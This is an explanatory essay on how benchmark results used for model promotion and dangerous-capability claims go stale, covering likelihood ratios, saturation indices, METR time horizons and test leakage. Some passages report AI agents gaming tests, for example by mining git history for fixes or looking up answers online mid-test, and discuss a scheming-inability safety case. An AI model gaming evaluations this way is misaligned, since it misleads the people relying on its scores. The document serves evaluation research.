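# How benchmark results go stale, and when a claim based on them should lapse

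## What a promotion claim is and how a benchmark supports it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which people use to compare AI systems. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), adopts a definition in which the tasks and the metric become a benchmark once researchers take them up as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". Developers now also use the scores to decide whether to release a model, replace one system with another, or treat a model as too weak to be dangerous. A benchmark result is often their main evidence for these decisions, and that evidence can weaken over time even though the recorded score doesn't change.

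Suppose a software team must decide whether to replace its coding agent, a program in which a language model reads, edits and runs code, with a new one. The team requires the new agent to beat the old one by a set margin on a test that one of its engineers wrote 14 months ago. The new agent does, but whether the team should switch depends on facts the score doesn't show. The test's tasks may have been in the training data of the new agent's model. The team may have spent weeks tuning the new agent on those tasks. Or both agents may now solve nearly all the tasks, so that the margin depends on a few unusual ones.

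Each question or task in such a test is an item. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls an item a task and each attempt at it a trial. Its engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs. Items that share a form and a method of solution make up a challenge family, such as all the items that plant one type of bug in one kind of repository. An agent that has learned a family's method of solution does better on every item in it, so a hundred items from four families may provide far less evidence than a hundred unrelated items. The harness is the software around the model that presents the items, supplies tools and memory, and collects the answers.

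A held-out set consists of items that nobody has used to build, tune or select the system under test. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), a study of agents that learn from experience, set its held-out items aside before assembling the stream of tasks that the agents learned from. It froze each agent's memory and skills during the test and used no test results in later updates. One of the methods also needed items for accepting or rejecting new skills, so the study kept a separate set for that purpose, because items used to decide what an agent keeps are no longer held out. An outside body can also run a held-out test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now tests models on data that their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

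### Candidates, incumbents and promotion

The new agent in the example is the candidate, and the agent in use is the incumbent. Self-improving agents propose changes to their own prompts, tools or code and keep the ones that test well. Researchers who build them call replacing the incumbent with the candidate a promotion, but their rules for it differ. In *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system in production, a candidate must at least equal the incumbent on a combined score, then hold up against it online, and then get a human's approval. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, is stricter about scores. The candidate must not score lower than the incumbent on either of two sets of tasks and must score higher on at least one.

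All such rules act on a test score, but the team wants to know how the system will perform on work outside the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines V(A) as the average score that system A would earn over the whole population of tasks that matter, and treats the test as a sample of n tasks from that population. Candidate B improves on A only if V(B) − V(A) is above zero, or above some margin that makes the change worthwhile. A promotion without such an improvement is false, whatever the test score. In the paper's experiments, a small language model repeatedly revised a program that classifies land by its forest cover, and the researchers checked every promotion against 50,000 examples that the search never used. Under the worst of the promotion rules they compared, 20.7% of promotions were false. Classification is very different from a coding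 agent's work, so this figure will not carry over directly, but it shows that about one in five promotions can be false under an ordinary rule of "keep whatever scores higher".

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a run in which the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The researchers do not offer this rise as evidence of generalization beyond the benchmark, because the system used that benchmark to choose which rewrites to accept. They tested for transfer separately.

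A promotion claim is a claim, based on an evaluation, that a system is fit to move up a stage. The term also applies to decisions that don't involve self-improving agents. A company that releases a model promotes it from the laboratory to the public. A developer that declares a model to be below a danger threshold also promotes it, from a stage where it might need special safeguards to one where it does not. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to build chemical or biological weapons, and then assess whether a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that most such policies compare evaluation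 results with thresholds like these. Such a comparison may not involve an incumbent system.

### Rule-in and rule-out claims

The coding team makes a rule-in claim, that this system can do the work or does it better. The developer with the danger threshold makes a rule-out claim, that this system cannot do a certain dangerous thing. High scores support a rule-in claim, and a few clean successes go a long way towards establishing it. A rule-out claim relies on low scores, but after any failure it remains possible that a better prompt, a better tool or one more attempt would have succeeded. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot. They propose restating "cannot" as the claim that the model succeeds less often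 than some threshold rate p₀, which a finite number of trials can support or fail to support.

The LessWrong essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that a model which fails such a test is probably safe, while a model which passes is not clearly dangerous. This is compatible with the reverse view, because the essay is about tests much easier than the harm itself. A model that cannot answer textbook biology questions is unlikely to be able to coach anyone through building a weapon, so failing the easy test is good evidence of safety, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. Lawrence Chan of METR says that laboratories implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety, as reported in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Once a model passes the test, the developer can no longer use a low score to argue that the model is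 safe, even though the pass does not show that it is dangerous.

A low score can also be sound and still fail to support the claim based on it. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. It argued that such harm requires both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and that the model had failed tests of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that requirement. In 2012 a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, with no stealth involved. If the reviewers are right, the model's failure on stealth tests does not rule out harm that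 needs no stealth, and adding more items of the same type would not help. Rule-in claims run the same risk. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), borrowing from the theory of school testing, holds that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the domain they stand for.

### What a pass is worth

Guidance on running benchmarks tends to stop before this point. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document that Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, puts the interpretation of results out of scope. Medicine has a usable tool. Doctors judge a test by its likelihood ratio, and for a promotion claim the ratio is

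evidential value = (chance that a fit system passes) ÷ (chance that an unfit system passes).

To use the ratio, the team turns its prior belief into odds, multiplies them by the ratio, and turns the result back into a probability. Suppose that when the team's test was new, a fit candidate passed with probability 0.9 and an unfit one with probability 0.1, so the ratio for a pass is 9. If the team thought beforehand that the candidate was as likely to be fit as not, a pass moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 and raises the team's confidence from 50% to 90%.

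Suppose that 14 months later the items have leaked into the training data for new models. A fit candidate still passes with probability 0.9, but an unfit one has been trained on enough of the answers to pass with probability 0.6. The ratio is now 1.5, so a pass raises the same even prior only to 60%. The same score has become weaker evidence that the candidate is fit.

Most of the damage comes from the ratio's denominator, the probability that an unfit system passes. Once that reaches 0.6, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if every fit system passes. A low prior makes the problem worse. If only one candidate in five is usually fit, a pass on the fresh test raises the probability of fitness to 69%, but a pass on the leaked test raises it to only 27%, so the candidate is still probably unfit. Leakage weakens the evidence from a failure less. Starting from an even prior, a failure lowers the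 probability of fitness to 10% on the fresh test and 20% on the leaked one, so a team can keep using a leaked test to reject candidates long after it should have stopped using it to approve them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to rule-out claims, where a model passes if many attempts to draw out harmful behaviour all fail. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 against a dangerous model and 0.1 against an acceptable one, its failure favours the acceptable model by a factor of 9, but if it succeeds with probability 0.9 against both, its failure is no evidence either way. The rarity of the harm matters just as much. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench. If the question is whether it misbehaves on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, Kaur's figures imply that this result favours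 the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which raises an even prior of safety to 93%. If the question is 0.1% against 0.05%, the factor is 1.3 and the prior rises only to 56%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes that prompts are roughly independent, which they would not be in a test made of a few challenge families.

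Statisticians disagree about what evidence is. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) distinguishes a tradition based on comparing likelihoods, a Bayesian one based on how far data raise belief, and one based on how reliably a procedure catches errors. The disagreement matters little here because the third approach can lead to a ratio of the same form as the first. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) takes the third approach and arrives at the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is true divided by the chance when it is false, which it links to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. People can also agree on a ratio without sharing a prior. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, a medical paper, says one strength of likelihood ratios is that they do not depend on how common the disease is.

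The team has to estimate the two pass rates itself. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked a similar question about its evidence, namely whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The two reviewers who did this work found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", which seems a good reason not to state the estimates too precisely. The team can still get a rough figure by running agents it already knows to be poor and counting how many pass.

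Four things push the ratio towards 1. When a benchmark is saturated, the best systems all score near the ceiling, so a worse candidate scores higher almost as often as a better one. Leakage raises the unfit system's chance of passing, as in the example, because test items or their answers have reached the system before or during the test. Adaptive reuse also raises that chance, because a team that shapes each new candidate by the last one's results on the same items ends up selecting for luck and for quirks of those items. Faults in items or scoring can lower a fit system's chance of passing, for example through a wrong answer key, or raise an unfit system's chance through a flaw in the harness.

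A fault in the harness can even look like progress. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that appeared to beat an older one at database queries. Much of the gain disappeared after an Anthropic engineer fixed a harness defect that the newer model had happened to avoid because it habitually capped its queries. Some of these effects reverse for rule-out claims. Leakage inflates scores and so tends to raise a false alarm, while a harness that breaks the model's tools lowers scores and gives false reassurance.

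### From design to retirement

Stanford HAI divides the life of a benchmark into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement, and scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Most did best at design and worst at implementation, the stage when the scoring script is written. Few of the criteria cover the last two stages, when benchmarks start to decay. There are 14 for design, 11 for implementation and 19 for documentation, but only three for maintenance. Retirement has none because the researchers could not grade it for benchmarks still in use.

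*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated, by an index built on the spread of the top five scores. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already highly saturated, so a benchmark may be saturated at 14 months. Keeping the test items private did not visibly help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Larger tests were less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news when the test is valid and systems have mastered the task.

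A benchmark needs revision during its useful life, and decay is only one of the reasons. *CARE* rebuilds its tests from the company's latest service policy, so a candidate is tested on the current rules, but its score doesn't show how it would have done under the old ones. Other benchmarks stay in use despite known defects. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository bugs, have tests that reject correct solutions. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) still uses 50 tasks from Verified, each worth two percentage points of the score on that set, alongside two other sets to measure an agent after its rounds of self-modification.

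Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark designers to write down at the outset what will trigger revision, expansion or retirement. The coding team could have done this 14 months ago. It could also have given its promotion claims a validity window, the period or set of conditions within which a result can serve as evidence. When the window closes, the claim lapses, which means it is unsupported but not necessarily false. The agent the team promoted last spring may well be better, but the team would need a new result to say so.

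## Checking whether a benchmark still separates systems

The coding team's test can support a switch to the new agent only if better agents still score higher on it than worse ones. High scores can be a sign that a test no longer separates agents, but they don't prove it. The team has to compare the gap between agents' scores with the gap that luck alone would produce. Agents that score 95% and 98% on a test of 5,000 items almost certainly differ in ability. If five agents score between 76% and 80% on a test of 200 items, they may not.

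### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn this comparison into an index that anyone can compute from a leaderboard. They take the five best scores, expressed as fractions, and call the highest s₁ and the fifth s₅. They use five because a shorter list gives unstable results and a longer one starts to include models well behind the leaders.

They then estimate how far luck could move the gap between first and fifth. A score is an average over a limited number of items, so a different selection of items would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference, and for the gap it is roughly

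SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ m ),

where m is the number of items that the calculation credits the test with. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the saturation index is exp(−R²):

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE, index = exp(−R²).

The index falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high from there.

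Akhtar and colleagues set m to n to the power α, where n is the actual number of items and α is 0.5, so a test of 500 items counts as about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If m were equal to n, the largest would have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The smaller m makes benchmarks of different sizes easier to compare, but it isn't an estimate of how many independent items a test contains.

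Suppose the best score on the leaderboard for a 500-item test is 88% and the fifth-best is 80%, a gap of 8 percentage points. The result depends on α as follows.

| α | Items counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 51.5 points | 0.16 | 0.98 | very high |
| 0.5 | about 22 | 10.9 points | 0.73 | 0.58 | moderate |
| 1 | 500 | 2.3 points | 3.47 | nearly 0 | very low |

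The same five scores can therefore indicate a test that is nearly useless or one that works very well. Across all 60 benchmarks in the study, the ranking from most to least saturated stayed fairly similar when α changed. Its correlation with the default ranking was 0.88 for α = 0 and 0.92 for α = 1. But only 23.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin for α = 0, and 18.3% for α = 1. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the underlying signal is stable. That seems fair for ranking benchmarks against each other, but a team can't rely on the bin to tell whether its own test has passed a given threshold. The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks also depends on the choice of 0.5.

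Computing the index both ways shows how much it depends on α. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Counting all 500 items lowers it to 0.14, which indicates low saturation. On LiveBench, a test whose maintainers regularly update its questions, the leaders scored around 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Counting all items lowers its index only from 0.99 to about 0.70, so the finding that its leaders score close together depends much less on α.

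The bin names can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues give a conventional test, which treats the first and fifth models as statistically alike if the gap between them is under 1.96 standard errors. A gap of exactly that size has an index of 0.02, so a benchmark with a slightly higher index can have "low" saturation and still fail to distinguish first from fifth. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22 in the study's data. Akhtar and colleagues describe its power to discriminate as strong, but at their default setting it fails their test. When every item is counted, the gap is almost nine standard errors and the description is right.

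### Comparing two systems on the same items

The coding team is comparing only two agents and can do better than this formula, which adds the uncertainties of the two scores as though each agent had attempted its own random selection of items. But both agents attempt the same items, and items that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. Items that both solve or both fail add nothing to the gap between the scores, so the evidence of a difference comes from the items that only one agent solves.

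Suppose the candidate solves 440 of 500 items and the incumbent 430, a gap of 2 points. With all 500 items counted, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The team then compares the results item by item and finds that the candidate solved 14 items that the incumbent failed, while the incumbent solved four that the candidate failed. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only these 18 items. If the agents were equally good, each item would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. If the agents had disagreed on 114 items, split 62 to 52, the gap would still be 2 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

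The team can run this test because it has both agents' results on every item, which a leaderboard that lists only total scores wouldn't provide. The team should still run each agent several times on each item and check that the 14 items don't come mostly from one challenge family.

### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest achievable score, and stagnated when they are indistinguishable but well below it. The cause of stagnation may be a limitation that current models share, a noisy or insensitive test, or a defect in the items. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. A team that discards a stagnated test may lose one that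 would have become useful again.

The index doesn't distinguish benchmarks whose leaders have reached the ceiling from those whose leaders have similar scores below it. Calculating it requires an estimate of the ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench is in the study's very highly saturated group although its leaders failed about a fifth of it, and the study describes this as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are better understood as those whose leaders have similar scores, whether or not those scores are near the maximum.

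To find out whether a benchmark can still separate the best agents, a team must look at the items those agents still fail. Some may have wrong answer keys, or scoring scripts that reject correct solutions. In that case the highest achievable score is below 100%, and the agents may already have reached it. If the failed items are sound and every agent fails the same ones, a better agent could still score higher. If an agent fails different items from run to run, that suggests it can do the work but not reliably, and more trials would measure how reliable it is.

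When scores bunch at the real ceiling, the agents may have mastered the task, or the test may lack the items that would expose their differences. A total score can't settle which, because an agent can score 99% and still entirely lack a skill that accounts for 1% of the items. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting scores by subskill for this reason. They also found documented quality problems, such as leakage or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. In their slides, they call saturation on a test with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

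A system can master a benchmark and still get a few questions wrong. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions a question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. It is something of a trick question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and people miss it too. Epoch AI suspects that such slips matter little in practice, because a system doing a larger task would probably catch its own mistake. A test can still separate systems after they match human experts. Epoch AI points to optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where systems can keep improving on each other after passing the human result.

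A test of a mastered task can still support some promotion claims. Suppose the coding team's current agent and its candidate each solve 97% of 500 sound items, and each solves six items that the other fails. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their solve rates extends about 1.4 points either side of zero. The team can't claim that the candidate is better, but it can claim that the candidate is at most about 1.4 points worse on tasks like these. That may be enough to justify promoting the candidate if it is also much cheaper to run.

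### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues looked for design features that could tell a team whether a benchmark still separates systems, since measuring this directly takes work. They went through 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks, which were between 1 and 114 months old. Saturation was high in 15 of them and very high in 14.

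Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors in a regression that considered the recorded properties together. The evidence on age is weaker than this suggests, because the raw trend was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. The study also compared old and young benchmarks at a single point in time rather than following any benchmark as it aged, which would be more useful to a team assessing its own test.

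The correlation between test size and the index follows partly from the formula. More items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. If the leaderboard with scores of 88% and 80% came from 5,000 items instead of 500, its index at the default setting would be 0.18 instead of 0.58. Larger tests do detect smaller differences, so the advice to build them is sound, but the correlation is not independent evidence for it.

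The claim about private test sets has the least support. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues list private sets under "myth busting" and say that they have no protective effect, but the study had only four private benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, the best possible result for privacy, a simple count would have missed the usual 5% threshold. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6.5% of the time. The study gives good reason not to assume that a private test still separates systems, but it doesn't show that privacy fails to help.

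Keeping test items private makes leakage less likely, but as models improve at the task, their scores will eventually bunch near the top of even a private test. A team might reasonably want a private test to make high scores easier to trust, whether or not it helps separate the leading models.

Other design choices made little visible difference, and none of them removes the need to check the scores. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were no less saturated than those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests did show less saturation at comparable ages. That is the most encouraging result for test designers, although the groups in that comparison also differed in age.

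### METR's measurement ceiling

A measurement can also run out of range when its result has no obvious maximum. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is measured. METR times paid professionals as they attempt most of the tasks. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

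To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs long tasks that the model usually fails as well as short ones that it usually completes. Without enough failures, METR must extend the fitted curve beyond the data to reach 50%, and the estimate is then a better guide to the least the model can do than to the most. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artifact.

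METR (2026) had already enlarged its suite in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228, to measure more capable systems. Of the 228 tasks, 31 took people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. By February METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

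In March, METR (2026) had already reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as the suite saturated. Correcting a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. The saturation index has a similar weakness because it depends on α. A team can check its own test for this sensitivity by repeating the analysis with another defensible method. If the results change a lot for the newest systems but barely change for older ones, the newest systems are probably near the limit of what the test can measure.

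In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's suite has reached its limit only for people who accept 50% success. He argues that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. He is right that the ceiling depends on the required success rate, since a model reaches 80% reliability on shorter tasks, where the suite has more data, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon. But METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort it. Changing the required success rate also changes the claim. A team that switches from 50% to 80% is now making a claim about reliability, and it must compare the incumbent at 80% too.

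A benchmark can also separate systems poorly in the middle of its scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two systems with horizons of 5 and 20 minutes may be closer in ability than the fourfold ratio suggests.

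METR has since extended the suite. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 16-hour limit applies to the suite METR used in May, so it is no reason to dismiss a longer horizon measured on the new tasks. That horizon needs its own limit, which depends on how many of the new tasks models still fail and how well METR knows the human times, which are estimates for the added long tasks.

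Some of the new tasks may be too hard to separate models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A task that every model fails can still show when one first succeeds, but until then it separates models no better than a task that every model solves.

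## Checking whether test items have leaked

A benchmark can show a clear gap between two agents because one of them has seen the answers. The coding team needs to find out whether its candidate's model trained on the test's tasks and, if so, how much of the candidate's score that explains.

### How answers reach a system

The simplest way for test items to leak is through a copy of the test in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. It also examines hidden tests, which a coding benchmark runs on a submission without showing them to the agent. When the researchers got the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a task on musical harmony, it gave four vocal ranges that appear only in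 the hidden test. Harmony textbooks also give standard vocal ranges, so this is weaker evidence of a leak than a match on an arbitrary value would be.

A developer can delete every exact copy of a test from its training data and still train on the test's content. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what deletion misses, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data. A translation would also get past a filter that looks for the original wording. Developers often train one model on another's output, so if the older model was trained on the test, its output can pass the answers to a new model whose developer never handled the test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can also teach it the answers if the exercises include test questions, even when no written solution is provided.

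Coding tests can also leak through a project's version history. Test designers often use real bugs that a project has since fixed, and git, the program most projects use to track changes, stores every version. If the agent's copy of the project includes later versions, it includes the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. Before editing anything, the agent searched the project's history for the issue number and found the change it needed. The researchers' default harness prevents this by replacing the history with a new one that contains only the buggy version.

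Removing the later history and rerunning the test shows how much this kind of leak raised each model's score, and the drops can differ enough to change which model ranks first. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) did this for SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 repository tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points, falling from 57.45% to 50.58%, while GPT-5.4 lost 3.32 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same defect in 300 tasks in several programming languages, caused by a clean-up script that had covered only the Python projects. Of the eight models it retested, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

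Some evaluators leave the history in place and forbid the commands that read it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts a successful run as a failure if its log contains either of two such commands. This also penalises an agent that used one of them for an innocent reason, so deleting the later history is better where the harness allows it.

### Answers found during the test

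An agent with web access can look up answers while it takes a test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, calls this solution contamination and points out that it can happen even when the test items are newer than the model.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the sources used by three of Perplexity's search agents included copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The rate was about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 2% to 4% in GPQA (graduate-level science questions). When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole Humanity's Last Exam score is about half a point. The count covers only Hugging Face, though, and answers can be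 on many other sites.

In a wider study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much higher exposure on some tests. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to check whether the pages the agent opened gave away the answers. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the pages gave away the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. On MedQA, which draws on US licensing exams, they gave away 34 of 1,273.

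The largest inflation that Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no sign of the benchmark (20.8%). But by their count, the agent found the answer to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points. The 72 questions outside the group of 77 may also have been easier.

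Evaluators can check whether an agent looked up answers during a test by reading its logs of searches, pages and commands. CAISI did this for its own past evaluations, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and people to confirm them. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 succeeded by finding a solution online three times and o3 once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 copied from a newer version of the code twice. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current agents do this. A team that buys an agent as a service may be unable to check, because commercial systems return a summary and a list of web addresses rather than the full log, according to Wang and colleagues.

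### Looking for traces of training

Leakage in training happens before the test begins, so the test logs contain no record of it. Evaluators can only look for signs of it in the training data or in the model's behaviour.

A marker string, or canary, is a long random string that a benchmark's designers put in every file. Developers can search their data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on such a file. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists marker strings among the checks that take the least effort. They work only if the designers added them before publication, and they miss any copy without the string, such as a single question that someone pasted into a forum.

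An auditor can check for text overlap without any preparation by the test's designers, by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) made such searches practical on internet-scale collections and found heavy overlap with many widely used benchmarks. But most developers don't publish their training data, so an outsider usually has to search a public collection instead. A match there shows only that a developer could have picked up the item. Rephrased questions also often get past filters based on text overlap, according to earlier work cited in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026).

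Oren and colleagues devised a test that uses the order of the items. A benchmark's file usually lists them in an arbitrary order, so a model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to give that order the highest probability than any other. The auditor compares the probability the model assigns to the items in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to many random orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 random ones, the chance of that result for a model not trained on the file is 1 in 100. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The test also fails if the model was trained on the items separately, in another order or in paraphrase, and it can raise a false alarm if the published order runs from easy to hard.

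Membership inference tests whether a model predicts a text more easily than it would if the text were new to it. This rarely works for a single item. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that most earlier methods fail because models train on enormous collections and usually process each text only once. Newer methods combine weak signals from many items. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of these newer methods on 25 models, and the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases.

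The three methods failed in different ways. In one trial, Zarzecki and colleagues tested each method on four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, using both text the models had trained on and similar text they had not.

| Method | What it needs | Correct in the Pythia trial | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | similar items that the model has certainly not seen | 28 of 32 | false alarms when the two sets differ in style or subject |
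| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | enough text to train a second model that writes the comparison items | 12 of 32 | a benchmark contains too little text |
| CoDeC | the model's probabilities | 16 of 32 | it can't tell seen items from similar unseen ones |

CoDeC measures how often a model becomes less confident about an item after seeing another item from the same test. The paper that introduced it claims it avoids the low detection rates and narrow assumptions of earlier methods. In the Pythia trial, it flagged all 32 cases even though half were clean, so a positive result was no evidence that the model had trained on those particular items.

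Reinforcement learning makes leaks even harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) exposed models to half the questions in each benchmark, tried 10 methods for telling the two halves apart, and concluded that reinforcement learning conceals the exposure. Methods for finding leaks that occur during reinforcement learning are also new. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) built a benchmark for testing them because none was known to exist.

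### When a check finds nothing

A check that finds no leak may have had little chance of finding one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share of a test that a check is likely to catch:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √n),

where n is the number of items and e measures how well the check separates seen items from unseen ones. To find e, the auditor takes the difference between the check's average scores on the two kinds of item and divides it by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. The constant 2.49 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the leak.

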